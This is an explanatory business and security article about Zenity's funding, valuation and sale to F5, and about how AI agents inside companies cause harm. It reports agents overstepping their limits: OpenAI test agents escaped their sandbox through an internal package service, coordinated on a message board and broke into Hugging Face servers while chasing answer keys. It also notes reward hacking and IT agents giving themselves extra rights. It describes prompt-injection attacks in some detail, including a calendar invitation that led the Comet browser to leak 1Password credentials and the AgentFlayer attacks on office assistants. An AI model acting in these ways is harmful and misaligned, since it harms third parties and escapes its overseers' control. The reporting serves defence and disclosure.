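# Zenity's $125 million funding round and the business of securing companies' AI agents

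## AI agents in companies and the business Zenity built on them

On 3 August 2026 Zenity, an Israeli company whose software monitors the AI agents that other companies use, announced that it had raised $125 million. The venture capital firm Norwest led the round, and funds tied to SoftBank, Hitachi and LG joined it (Zenity, 2026). On 3 December the network and security company F5 agreed to buy Zenity, Otto reported in *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million* (2026).

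### How an agent handles a support ticket

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses steps and carries them out using tools, accounts and data that its owner has given it. The US standards institute NIST, in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), defines an agent as consisting of at least one generative model and "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. The model only produces text. When that text contains a request for a tool, the scaffolding, which is ordinary code, runs the tool.

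Suppose a customer tells an online shop that her parcel never came and asks for a refund. Her ticket starts the agent automatically. The scaffolding gives the model the ticket, the shop's standing instructions and a list of the available tools with a description of each. The model responds with a plan to look up the order, check the carrier's tracking record, compare the case with the refund policy, and then either pay the refund or pass the ticket to a person. It first makes a tool call, a structured line of text that names a tool and gives the details the tool needs, here the order number. The scaffolding sends the request to the order database and adds the reply to the model's input, and the model chooses its next step based on that reply. If the tracking record shows that the parcel went to an old address, the model changes the plan. The loop continues until the refund is sent, the customer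 has her answer and the ticket is closed.

To do this work, an agent needs accounts with the right permissions on each of the order database, the payment system and the mailbox. Agents often act, in Otto's words, "with an employee's authority". In the payment system, a refund from the agent can then look exactly like one that a support clerk typed in. The system can check whether the account may issue refunds, but not whether this refund was a good idea.

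The customer cannot open the payment system herself, but the agent can, and it acts on what she wrote. Security specialists speak of a "confused deputy" when someone with few rights gets a program with many rights to do what they could not do directly. The term appears in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the directorate's cyber security centre wrote with five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. In one of its scenarios, a company grants a ticket agent broad access when it switches the agent on, and the agent keeps relying on that first approval instead of checking each request.

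A chatbot's mistake produces bad text, which a person may or may not act on, while a ticket agent can pay out money by mistake. NIST's notice makes about the same distinction. It covers systems that can make "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself" and leaves out chatbots that do not act on their own. On that reading, an assistant that drafts replies for a clerk would be covered only if it could also send them itself.

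Gordon (2026) reports in *SoftBank, Hitachi, LG back Zenity's $125 million Norwest-led round* that Zenity focuses on regulated industries such as banking, telecommunications and health care, where companies increasingly give AI agents customer-facing work like support and ticketing.

### Where the agents run

Companies run agents in three places. Some agents come with online business software the company already rents, such as Microsoft Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office programs. Others run on employees' devices. For example, the agent in the code editor Cursor reads and changes files on a programmer's laptop. A third group runs in the public cloud, where a company's engineers build custom agents on a service such as Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore.

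Where an agent runs largely determines who can see what it does and who can stop it. With rented software, the vendor runs the agent and decides which records and controls its customers get. On a laptop, a security product generally needs some access to the machine itself. In the cloud, the company's engineers write the agent, so they can build checks into it, though they may not think to. Zenity sells one product for all three, and much of it works through connections to other companies' platforms. Otto points out that these connections let Zenity enforce its rules only as far as each platform allows, and that agents rarely stay on one platform.

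### Guarding the model, the prompt or the action

A shop can secure its AI ticket agent by guarding the model, the prompt or the agent's actions.

Guarding the model means training or choosing one that is less likely to obey instructions a stranger has hidden in a ticket, a trick known as prompt injection. Guarding the prompt means screening the text that goes into the model, and usually its output too. Guarding actions means checking each of the model's tool calls against the agent's job before the call reaches the payment system. This guard allows a $40 refund for a lost parcel but blocks an export of the full customer list, even if the ticket that led to the export looked harmless.

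Zenity sells its product on the argument that guarding agents' actions matters most. It says the industry has concentrated on models and prompts, while agents that can reach critical systems and make decisions need a different kind of security. Ben Kliger, its co-founder and chief executive, told Gordon that AI security had come in waves, "starting with models and securing prompts", and that putting the agent at the centre was new. Zenity sells this kind of security, so the claim needs testing.

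In August, Kliger could point to a disclosure by OpenAI that two of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment. They had hacked into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answer key to a cybersecurity test. Nothing in Gordon's account suggests that an outsider gave the models a malicious prompt, so a prompt filter would probably have caught nothing. That supports Kliger's view that actions need guarding. But the sealed environment was itself a limit on the models' actions, and its failure shows that a capable model may get around such limits. The case also involved a laboratory's hacking test, which is very different from a company's use of an agent to handle refunds.

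NIST, a US government body, sorts the defences differently from Zenity. It lists controls on the model, controls on the agent system, and human oversight, without ranking them. The second group includes prompt engineering, restrictions on data and tools, and continuous monitoring, so it largely combines the prompt and action defences that Zenity separates. Zenity's scheme has no separate layer for human oversight. For the ticket agent, that oversight could be as simple as requiring a clerk to approve every refund above $200.

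The six cyber agencies put more weight on the cheaper remedy of giving agents less power. They advise companies never to grant agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. If an agent cannot reach the customer list, the company needs no check to stop it exporting the list. The agencies also want companies to handle AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks, rather than as a separate discipline. That advice fits poorly with Kliger's hope, as he told Gordon, of building "a massive company in a massive category", though a company could follow it and still buy a specialist product.

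Even after a company has picked a robust model, screened the prompts and trimmed the permissions, some attacks will still get through. The value of a check on an agent's actions depends on how many of those attacks it stops and how many legitimate refunds it delays.

### From drag-and-drop apps to agents

Kliger and Michael Bargury, now the chief technology officer, founded Zenity in 2021, well over a year before ChatGPT came out, and the company did not initially work on AI agents. Both founders had served in Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, and had worked at Microsoft on its Azure cloud platform and on cloud security, according to Calcalist's *Zenity comes out of stealth with $5 million Seed round* (2021). The investment firms Vertex Ventures and UpWest led the seed round, when Zenity had 15 employees, according to VentureBeat. The round valued the company at $15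 million, according to Globes' *F5 to acquire Israeli cybersecurity co Zenity for $900m* (2026), which also gives a higher price for the eventual sale than Otto does.

Zenity's first product dealt with low-code and no-code applications, which are small business programs that people without programming skills build, often by dragging and dropping ready-made parts. An accounts clerk might use one such tool, Microsoft's Power Platform, to build an app that copies every incoming invoice from her mailbox into a shared table. According to Zenity (2023), Kliger and Bargury had seen at Microsoft how badly companies kept track of these apps. The company named data leaks, "implicit sharing" and misuse of identities among the dangers. For instance, if the clerk connects the app through her own login and then shares it with her team, her colleagues may be able to reach her mailbox even though nobody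 decided to give them access. Her app also skips the reviews that a programmer's code would go through. Zenity's software continuously scanned the parts of each app for breaches of company policy and risky third-party components.

In September 2023 Intel Capital, the chipmaker's venture arm, led a $16.5 million Series A, which brought Zenity's total funding to $21.5 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Israeli security governance platform startup Zenity raises $16.5M* (2023). The announcement treated generative AI as a complication that platform owners were adding to their low-code tools, but securing it soon became Zenity's business. Zenity says it began supporting Copilot Studio, the Microsoft tool with which office staff can build agents, in November 2023. When Microsoft's venture fund M12 led a further investment in July 2024, Zenity (2024) presented itself as a leader in securing "enterprise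 copilots and low-code development", a copilot being an AI assistant inside office software. Three months later, Third Point Ventures and DTCP co-led a $38 million Series B, and Zenity (2024) called itself "the leader in securing agentic AI" in the announcement.

In July, Zenity reported that a typical organisation had more than 79,000 applications built with copilots and low-code platforms, over 60% of them with serious security vulnerabilities. In October, it reported nearly 80,000 "AI agents, apps, and automations" per large enterprise, over 62% of them vulnerable. The two figures appear to come from the same research, described differently. Neither announcement breaks down the total, so it is unclear how many of the 80,000 were agents in any strict sense, and many may have been apps like the clerk's.

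Kliger said in M12's *Founders Feature* (2025) that the move to agents was "not a pivot, but a natural progression", because everything Zenity did for low-code apps applied directly to agents. M12 was an investor in Zenity when it published the interview, but much of his argument holds. In both cases, somebody without security training builds a program that runs on borrowed logins, and the security department may not know that it exists. Listing such programs and finding their risky settings is much the same job whether or not they contain a language model.

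A scan reveals less about an agent than about a simple low-code app. The app follows steps that its builder laid out, so scanning those steps shows most of what it will do. An agent chooses its steps as it works, so a scan can show what the ticket agent can reach but not what it will do with future tickets. Zenity therefore needed software that checks actions as they happen. It had a start on this too, since VentureBeat listed detecting anomalous app behaviour among the functions of the 2021 product, but stopping a step before it takes effect is harder than detecting unusual behaviour.

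Zenity's seed round, Series A, Series B and the $125 million round of August 2026 add up to $184.5 million, and Calcalist's *Zenity raises $125 million Series C* gives total funding of about $185 million. That total leaves almost nothing for M12's investment, whose size Zenity did not announce, unless the company counted it as part of the Series B.

Zenity did most of its hiring after April 2025. It had 52 employees at the time of the Series B, 32 of them in Israel, according to Calcalist's *Zenity raises $38 million Series B*. It had 70 by April 2025, when Globes included it in a list of promising start-ups and described its field as "AI Agent security and governance". By August 2026 it had more than 230, about 150 of them in Israel. Zenity ran research and development from Tel Aviv and sales, marketing and operations from New York, which is why Gordon calls it a Tel Aviv company and Otto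 calls it a New York one.

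## Who invested in August 2026, and on what terms

Norwest led the August round, which had nine investors. Qumra Capital, SoftBank Vision Fund 2, Hitachi Ventures and LG Technology Ventures were new investors, while Vertex Ventures, Third Point Ventures, DTCP and Intel Capital had backed Zenity before. Fenwick, Zenity's law firm in the deal, lists the same nine. So does *Foley Represents LG Technology Ventures as Investor in $125M Series C*, a notice from Foley & Lardner, which acted for LG's fund. The Jerusalem Post's *Huge exit* adds a tenth, Walden Catalyst, probably by mistake.

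A lead investor negotiates the price and other terms with the company, and the other investors generally accept them. The lead also usually invests the most. The three Asian funds joined this round but did not lead it, though they got much of the attention and the headline on Gordon's article puts them ahead of Norwest. Zenity's announcement gives no amount for any single investor, so the Asian funds may have supplied a tenth of the $125 million or half of it.

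Qumra invested in Zenity for the first time in August. Yoni Geifman, who made the investment, had led Intel Capital's earlier investment in the company before he moved to Qumra, Globes reports. He presumably knew the business better than the other new investors did, but because he had already backed Zenity, his decision was hardly an independent assessment of it.

Two earlier backers, UpWest and Microsoft's fund M12, are not on the August list of investors, but that does not mean they sold their shares. UpWest still held 5% to 6% of Zenity's shares in December, according to Globes.

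### Where the money went

In a funding round, a company creates new shares and sells them to investors. The money goes to the company and is called primary capital. Existing shareholders keep the same number of shares but own a smaller fraction of the company, which now has more cash. In a secondary sale, an existing shareholder sells shares to an investor, and the money goes to that shareholder instead of the company.

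Calcalist reports that around $10 million of Zenity's $125 million round was secondary, paid to some employees and founders for shares they sold. The remaining $115 million or so was primary capital, which went to the company.

Start-up employees often hold shares or options for years with no market to sell them on, and a secondary sale lets them take some cash before the company is sold or listed. Investors tend to watch how much the founders sell, because founders who have already cashed out have less reason to stay. Zenity's secondary sales were small. Globes reported in December that each founder owned 10%, so at the $500 million valuation it reported for August, the two together held about $100 million in shares. Even if Kliger and Bargury had been the only sellers, they would have sold less than a tenth of their shares.

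SecurityWeek's *Zenity Raises $125 Million in Series C Funding* puts the total raised since 2021 at $180 million, not about $185 million. The gap probably comes from rounding, since Zenity gave its total after the Series B as "over $55 million", and another $125 million makes $180 million. ZoomInfo's *How Much Did Zenity Raise?* lists M12 among the Series B investors, which would explain why the higher total does not list its investment separately. Both totals include the August secondary sales, so Zenity itself received closer to $175 million.

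Zenity said it would spend the new money on its product, on expansion, particularly in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, and on Zenity Labs, its research team, which looks for ways to attack AI agents. It did not say how much would go to each. Zenity's staff grew by about 30 between August and December, to roughly 260, while the number in Israel rose by only about 10, going by The Jerusalem Post's count for December. The figures are rounded, but most of the new employees were probably outside Israel, which fits the plan to expand abroad.

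### What the shares cost

Zenity did not announce a valuation, and Kliger declined to give Gordon one. Globes reported in December that the August round had valued the company at $500 million. Deutscher (2026), in *F5 to acquire AI agent security specialist Zenity for $700M*, cites a report on Calcalist's English-language site that the sale price was $200 million above the last valuation, which also implies $500 million. The two Israeli outlets may have shared a source, so their agreement only modestly supports the figure.

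Globes does not say whether the $500 million valuation is pre-money, which excludes the new money raised, or post-money, which includes it. The difference changes how much of Zenity the investors got for their $125 million. The table shows both cases, calculated from the reported figure. It assumes that investors paid the same price for existing shares as for new ones, though buyers often get a discount on existing shares.

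| If the $500 million was | Value before the new money | Value after it | Share of Zenity that $125 million bought | What a 10% stake shrank to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| post-money | $385 million | $500 million | 25% | 7.7% |
| pre-money | $500 million | $615 million | about 20% | 8.1% |

The value rises by only $115 million in both rows because the other $10 million of the $125 million round went to shareholders who sold shares. The last column is for a shareholder who owned 10% before the round and neither bought nor sold. Valuations reported in the press are usually post-money, so 25% is perhaps the more likely figure.

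The shareholdings that Globes published in December also put a rough upper limit on Norwest's investment. Globes ranks Intel Capital, with 12% to 13%, as the largest shareholder after Vertex, so Norwest must own less than 13%. At the August price, that stake would have cost at most $65 million if the valuation is post-money, or $80 million if it is pre-money. If Globes has the holdings right, Norwest may have supplied half of the round or a little more, but not nearly all of it, and the other eight investors put in at least $45 million between them.

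Investors in a Series C usually buy preferred shares, which entitle them to get their money back in a sale before ordinary shareholders receive anything. That protection makes a preferred share worth more than an employee's ordinary share. A headline valuation tends to overstate what the whole company is worth because it applies the price of the newest shares to all shares. Zenity has not published the rights attached to the August shares. Globes mentions representatives of Vertex and Third Point on the board, but Zenity has not said whether any new investor got a seat.

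### What SoftBank, Hitachi and LG stood to gain

A venture firm like Norwest invests to sell its shares later for more than it paid. A fund tied to a large company generally wants that too, but its parent company can also get an early look at technology it may need, gain some influence over a supplier, and resell the product to its own customers.

When M12 invested in 2024, Microsoft could gain from Zenity's success even if M12's shares never rose in value. Zenity's software monitors Microsoft's Copilot, among other things, and a bank that is nervous about Copilot may be more willing to buy it if another company sells a way to control it.

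Foley & Lardner describes LG's fund as an investor in early-stage start-ups that seeks to help them "develop strategic partnerships with LG companies". Zenity, on its third large round, was well past that stage, which may hint that LG cared about a partnership at least as much as the price. A partnership could help Zenity win customers in South Korea, where its client list was growing, Kliger told Gordon. Neither LG nor Hitachi has announced a partnership with Zenity as part of the round.

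The Next Web's *Zenity raises $125m to secure AI agents, not models* (2026) describes the new backers as "all firms deploying agents in their own businesses". This is too broad, because Qumra is an investment fund and Zenity's announcement names only one customer with a tie to the new investors. Gordon says more carefully that the new backers operate in industries that are adopting agents.

That one customer is SoftBank Corp., the Japanese telecoms and technology business within SoftBank Group, which is behind Vision Fund 2. Tadashi Iida, SoftBank Corp.'s head of information security, says in the announcement that Zenity "enables us to confidently deploy AI agents across the enterprise".

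Iida's statement is decent evidence that a large telecoms company uses the software and that its security chief is willing to be associated with it, since his reputation could suffer if the product fails. But he does not say how many agents Zenity monitors for SoftBank Corp., how much SoftBank Corp. pays, how many attacks the software has stopped or how often it has blocked legitimate work. Zenity also chose whom to quote, and a fund in the same group as SoftBank Corp. had just bought Zenity shares, which gain value as Zenity wins customers.

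Zenity's announcement does not give the date when SoftBank Corp. became a customer, so it does not show whether the contract or the investment talks came first. If SoftBank Corp. had been using Zenity for a year before Vision Fund 2 invested, the fund could have asked its sister company's engineers how well the product worked, and its decision to invest would count in the product's favour. If the talks came first, they might have helped Zenity win the contract.

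### How fast Zenity was growing

Zenity said in August that it had tripled its revenue in each of the past two years and was on track to triple it again. Globes' *Israeli AI security co Zenity raises $125m* (2026) specifies that the third tripling was expected in 2026. Two triplings make revenue nine times its starting level, and a third would make it 27 times that level, but Zenity did not give the starting figure.

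If the two completed triplings happened in 2024 and 2025, the starting point is 2023 revenue. The table shows how revenue would have grown from three hypothetical starting points.

| 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, if revenue tripled again |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | $1.5 million | $4.5 million | $13.5 million |
| $1 million | $3 million | $9 million | $27 million |
| $2.5 million | $7.5 million | $22.5 million | $67.5 million |

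Kliger told Calcalist that Zenity already generated "tens of millions of dollars in annual revenue", which taken literally means at least $20 million. If he was talking about 2025, the last full year, Zenity was near the bottom row of the table. If he instead meant annualized revenue as of August 2026, or the annual value of signed contracts, the middle row would fit.

F5's forecast points to the middle row. Deutscher reports that F5 expects Zenity to contribute $20 million to its revenue in fiscal 2027. F5's fiscal year begins in October, and The Jerusalem Post reports that F5 expects to complete the purchase in the second quarter, between January and March. F5 would then own Zenity for six to nine months of the fiscal year, so $20 million is equivalent to about $27 million to $40 million for a full year. If Zenity took in $67.5 million in 2026, it should contribute a good deal more than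 F5 forecasts.

The forecast is weak evidence on its own, because a buyer has reason to set a target it is sure to beat. Reported revenue also lags behind sales when a company grows quickly, since a one-year contract signed in December adds only a twelfth of its value to that month's revenue. Still, Zenity most likely had revenue of around $1 million in 2023 and was heading for $20 million to $30 million in 2026. Even on those figures, its growth would be much slower in 2027 if F5's forecast proved accurate.

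The starting figure matters because tripling is easiest when revenue is small. Most of Zenity's customers are very large companies, and a few contracts with them could take revenue from $1 million to $3 million. A third tripling, from $9 million to $27 million, takes $18 million more, nine times the increase in the first. It would be the most impressive of the three, but it was still a forecast with five months to go when Zenity announced the round. The Next Web also notes that the growth figures "come off a young base".

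It also affects how expensive the August shares were. At a valuation of $500 million, investors paid about 19 times the 2026 revenue in the middle row, but only about seven times the revenue in the bottom row. They will have seen the real accounts before they paid. Assaf Harel, the Norwest partner quoted in the announcement, said Zenity had the largest footprint of successful deployments among Fortune 1000 companies, the 1,000 largest in the United States by revenue. He didn't say how many customers Zenity had, and his firm had just invested in it.

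Zenity's staff more than quadrupled between the Series B and the August round, but its sales are harder to establish. The hiring also added to its salary costs, and Kliger declined to tell Gordon whether the company was profitable.

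## How an agent inside a company comes to do harm

Zenity's sales depend on companies believing that their own agents can harm them. An agent can do harm because an outsider planted instructions in something it reads, because the company gave it more access than its job needs, or because it pursued its task by means nobody intended. These causes often combine. For example, a planted instruction does more damage when the agent has more access.

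### Why an agent follows a stranger's instructions

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in something an agent reads, such as a support ticket, an email or a web page. An attacker can do this without a password as long as they can get text to the agent, and anyone can do that if an online shop's agent reads its support tickets.

Suppose a stranger sends the shop a support ticket about a late parcel and hides in it a request for another customer's address. If the agent treats the request as part of its job, it looks up the address and puts it in the reply, which the shop's own mail system sends to the stranger.

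Databases have a similar weakness, called SQL injection after the language programs use to give them commands. An attacker types a command into a form field meant for something like a surname. Programmers can prevent this by sending the program's command separately from the user's text. The database then cannot treat any of that text as an instruction, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*.

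A language model has no separate channel for commands. It receives the shop's instructions and the stranger's ticket as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments, and predicts what comes next from the whole sequence. Developers can label the ticket as data and train the model to give the shop's instructions priority. But the labels are more text for the model to interpret, and the training only makes it less likely to follow the stranger's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes such defences as attempts to "overlay a concept of 'instruction' and 'data'" on a technology that does not distinguish between the two.

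The NCSC thinks developers may never fully prevent prompt injection, according to ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*. The agency suggests treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a confused deputy that no patch will completely fix. If that is right, a company should assume that an injection will eventually succeed and limit what the agent can then do.

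### More access than the job needs

The six cyber agencies advise against giving agents broad access, but companies often do it anyway. Whoever sets up an agent rarely knows exactly which data it will need, and connecting the whole customer database is quicker than picking out a few fields.

Researchers at the security company Tenable built a travel-booking agent in Copilot Studio and gave it dummy customer data. With simple prompts, they got it to reveal credit-card details and change financial records, according to Petri's *Researchers Discover Major Data-Leak Risk in Microsoft Copilot Studio AI Agents*. A booking agent needs permission to edit bookings, but that permission need not cover every part of a booking, especially the financial details.

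An agent with broad permissions can also do harm without an attacker. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, describes an agent that handles IT tickets and can also reach the company's cloud console. While trying to fix a fault, it gives itself more rights or changes settings without authorisation. The Alliance's *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026) calls this a scope violation, meaning that the agent exceeds its intended task, authority or access.

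A company can't cut the permissions an agent needs to do its work. The shop's ticket agent must read orders and send email, and those two permissions are enough to leak an address. The order database checks whether the agent may read orders, the mail system checks whether it may send mail, and both checks pass. Neither system can detect that the address belongs to someone other than the person who wrote in. A check could catch the leak only if it used information about the agent's purpose and what the agent had just read.

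The records may not help much afterwards either. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68% of surveyed organisations could not clearly tell an agent's activity from a person's.

### Reaching the goal the wrong way

An agent can cause damage even when nobody attacks it and its permissions are sensible. If the shop tells its ticket agent to close as many tickets as possible, the agent could refund every complaint below its spending limit without checking the tracking records. It would close many tickets, but the shop would lose money.

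Training can strengthen such habits. Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, an automatic check scores the result, and training makes the steps behind a high score more likely. A model that gets a high score by fooling the check, which researchers call reward hacking, becomes more likely to do it again. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that was asked to recreate a software package. Instead, it found a flaw in the testing interface, copied the original package and received a high reward.

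Most overstepping by office agents is probably less dramatic than that. One of the Cloud Security Alliance's examples is a purchasing agent that is supposed to suggest suppliers but emails one of them to ask for a quote. The email may embarrass the company, or the supplier may just send a quote.

### A calendar invitation and a password vault

Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, has a built-in agent that can read pages, click buttons and fill in forms for the user. The agent works inside any account the user has logged in to. In September 2025 Perplexity announced a partnership with 1Password, whose software stores passwords in an encrypted vault, to make it easier for Comet's users to log in to websites. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes how Zenity's research team then got into the vault through Comet using a single calendar invitation.

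The attack worked only if the victim used Comet with 1Password's browser extension installed and unlocked, and asked Comet to deal with the invitation. In the set-up Zenity Labs tested, the extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours by default and signed the user in to the vault's website automatically.

Comet then read the invitation, including instructions that a person would probably overlook, and combined them with the user's request. It opened the vault, read a stored username and password, sent them to the attacker and told the user it had dealt with the meeting. In a second version, Comet changed the 1Password account's own password and sent the attacker the details needed to take the account over. Someone who controls the vault can get into most of the victim's other accounts.

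Each step looked permissible on its own. Comet read a calendar invitation that the user was entitled to read. It could open the vault because the user had already signed in, and it could view a password there because the user could. Sending the password out looked like loading a web page. 1Password requires a secret key as well as a password when someone signs in on a new device, which is a good defence against an outsider with a stolen password, but Comet was using a session that was already signed in. The visit to the vault would have looked strange only if compared with the user's original request, which was about a meeting.

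Zenity calls this a zero-click attack, a term that usually means the victim does not have to open or approve anything. The label is a stretch here, because the victim had to ask Comet to handle the invitation. It still makes some sense, since that is an ordinary request and people use such browsers to hand over chores like this. But someone who never gave an agent access to their calendar would have been safe from this particular attack.

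Zenity Labs reported its findings to both companies on 3 November 2025. Three weeks later, 1Password concluded that the behaviour was not a vulnerability in its product. In January it published Hall and Sen (2026), *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension*, which describes an "ecosystem-level risk" from agents that act on untrusted content with a user's permissions. Customers can now switch off automatic sign-in to the vault's website and make the extension ask before it fills in a password.

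By mid-February Perplexity had improved its detection of injections, made Comet ask for confirmation before sensitive actions more often, and added a way to block the agent from chosen websites. Zenity Labs considers blocking websites the strongest of these measures because it works no matter what the agent has read. Confirmation prompts are weaker because people who see many of them start clicking "yes" without thinking.

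In a press statement about the findings, Zenity said that Perplexity had addressed the underlying problem before publication. Zenity Labs was more cautious in its report, noting that automatic sign-in was still on by default and that users had to list each sensitive site themselves to keep Comet away from it. A company that kept Comet's default settings was still partly exposed.

Other browsers have the same weakness. In August 2026 Zenity published attacks on ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, and on Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. In the demonstrations, Atlas sent phishing messages to the victim's WhatsApp contacts and placed an order on Amazon, while Claude in Chrome leaked the contents of an inbox and shared the victim's files. According to SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*, the flaws in both products were still unpatched more than six months after Zenity reported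 them. OpenAI had acknowledged the report, and Anthropic had classified the findings as "informative". Zenity also told Google, Microsoft and Perplexity about its browser research, and CTech reports that some of the five companies issued fixes while others argued that their browsers were working as intended.

Michael Bargury, Zenity's chief technology officer, told CTech that this was "not a bug we can patch away". Zenity has a commercial interest in that view because it sells protection from outside the browser, but the NCSC, which has no such interest, reached much the same view of prompt injection in general. Bargury's remark goes too far when applied to an individual attack, though. Barring Comet from the vault's website would have stopped this one completely, even though Comet would still have been open to injection elsewhere.

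### AgentFlayer and the Copilot Studio flaw

Zenity demonstrated such attacks on office software before it turned to browsers. In August 2025, it presented AgentFlayer, a set of attacks on five widely used AI products, at the Black Hat security conference. The table is based on SecurityWeek's *Major Enterprise AI Assistants Can Be Abused for Data Theft, Manipulation*.

| Product | Condition for the attack | What the attacker could do | Response |
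|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | The user has connected Google Drive and asks ChatGPT to process the attacker's file | Steal API keys, the passwords that programs use | OpenAI patched it |
| Copilot Studio | The company's agent deals with people on the internet | Obtain customer records | Microsoft patched it |
| Cursor | The code editor's agent can read tickets in Jira, a task tracker | Steal login credentials | "Won't fix", according to Zenity |
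| Salesforce Einstein | The company has automated the handling of incoming cases | Redirect customers' messages by changing their email addresses | "Won't fix", according to Zenity; Salesforce says it fixed the flaw on 11 July 2025 |
| Gemini | The user asks for a customer's bank account | Make Gemini show the attacker's account instead | "Won't fix", according to Zenity; Google says its newer defences fix this type of issue |

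An attack on an agent that handles customers' messages automatically can succeed even when no employee is working, but the attacks on ChatGPT and Gemini start only when an employee asks for something.

Zenity found more than 3,000 Copilot Studio agents that interacted with the internet, and hundreds of companies' set-ups that matched the conditions for the Cursor and Einstein attacks. These were possible targets, and SecurityWeek did not report that criminals had attacked any of them. Google told SecurityWeek at the time that prompt injection was largely a subject of academic research and that attackers rarely used it.

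The attack on Copilot Studio came closest to targeting a real company's agent. The consulting firm McKinsey had built a customer-service agent that Microsoft featured in a video. Zenity built a simplified replica, gave it a file with about ten rows of customer information and access to records in Salesforce, and let it respond to email from any address, as McKinsey's did. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* reports that one email made the replica send back the entire file, and another made it send customer records from Salesforce. Nobody had to open or approve anything, so "zero-click" is accurate here.

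McKinsey's clients lost nothing, because Zenity attacked its own copy of the agent. Zenity Labs also writes of extracting the "entire CRM", the database of customer records, but the agent sent only dozens of records, as many as fitted in one email. A patient attacker could presumably have asked for more. Office 365 for IT Pros, a publication for people who run Microsoft's office software, says it is instinctively suspicious of security researchers' reports because so many are overhyped. Its *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) still describes Zenity's report as sobering reading.

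Zenity reported the flaw to Microsoft in February 2025. Microsoft rated it critical, issued a fix in April and paid Zenity a reward of $8,000. Based on its own tests, Zenity Labs believes the fix mainly screens incoming text for injections. The original emails no longer work, but Zenity Labs expects differently worded ones would. It did not publish an example that got through.

Zenity Labs recommends that companies specify exactly which addresses can trigger an agent. This is easy and effective for an agent that serves a few departments. But a customer-service agent has to accept messages from strangers, so the company has to rely more on restricting what the agent can look up and where it can send the results.

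### The break-in at Hugging Face

The demonstrations so far all needed an attacker. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without one.

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to exploit a software weakness to retrieve a hidden code. The agents worked on isolated computers with no direct internet access and could install software packages only through a service that OpenAI ran internally. They found unknown flaws in that service and used it both to reach the internet and as a message board for sharing discoveries. They then searched other companies' systems for solutions to their tasks. At Hugging Face, they used login credentials exposed online and other software flaws to run their own commands on dozens of servers.

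Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion by an autonomous agent system that moved through several groups of servers over a weekend. The company did not yet know whose model was behind it. OpenAI's security team received an alert about unusual activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July. There is little doubt about what happened, because Hugging Face published its account before OpenAI came forward and the two accounts agree on the main course of the attack.

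The agents got into a limited set of Hugging Face's internal datasets and obtained several credentials that its services used. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered the public models and datasets on its platform, though on 16 July it was still checking whether they had reached customer data. OpenAI says none of its own customers' data was affected. The agents also broke into someone else's application on Modal, a cloud platform, but found nothing useful there.

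OpenAI attributes much of this to agents persisting at tasks they could not solve. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents had already obtained the hidden code by cheating, but they had read online that the test also checked how an agent found the code, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for days in search of a proper solution. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and the extra attacks did not raise their scores.

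The agents also took instructions from one another. One paused after reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure. When another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, the first treated the message as authorisation and went ahead. This resembles prompt injection because the agent accepted a command from a source with no authority to give it, although no outsider had planted the message. Some agents refused to take part.

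Gordon reports that Kliger called the incident "an industry-defining moment" and took it as support for guarding agents' actions. But the conditions were very different from ordinary office use. OpenAI had told these models to hack, made them less likely to refuse, and left off the safeguards it uses for paying customers. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype OpenAI never intended to release.

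OpenAI later repeated the ExploitGym tests with the safeguards that had been missing, the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT in normal use. With them, models could become more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. The measurement is OpenAI's own, and a hacking test is a poor guide to the risk in a customer's office. But the result suggests that the laboratory conditions explain a large part of the agents' behaviour.

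Still, the servers belonged to Hugging Face, a real company that had no part in the test. Office agents also get impossible tasks, such as a refund request for an order that does not exist, and a more capable agent has more ways to keep trying. OpenAI expects that many other models, including ones anyone can download, will soon have comparable hacking ability.

Another of OpenAI's findings provides the best support for Kliger's argument for watching what agents do. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning as it worked, but had not switched them on for this test. It estimates that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI built these monitors itself, so the finding does not show that companies need an outside firm to do the monitoring.

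### How often agents cause harm

Documented attacks on agents in everyday use are much rarer than demonstrations. In 2026, Zenity Labs found one, an active campaign to steal login credentials through agent skills, which are add-on packages of instructions, sometimes with code, that teach an agent to do a particular job. People install such skills because they believe them to be useful, as they have long done with harmful phone apps. Zenity described the campaign in a review of that summer's Black Hat conference and announced a free service for testing skills at the same time, so it gained from the publicity. Even so, an active campaign is better evidence of danger than another attack on a replica. It also suggests that Google's reassurance from the year before was becoming outdated.

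Companies have little reason to publish their own accidents, so people in the industry rely on surveys. Zenity uses a figure from the Cloud Security Alliance, which reported in April 2026 that 47% of respondents had experienced a security incident involving an AI agent in the past year. The Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) states that Zenity paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The Alliance's own analysts processed and interpreted the answers.

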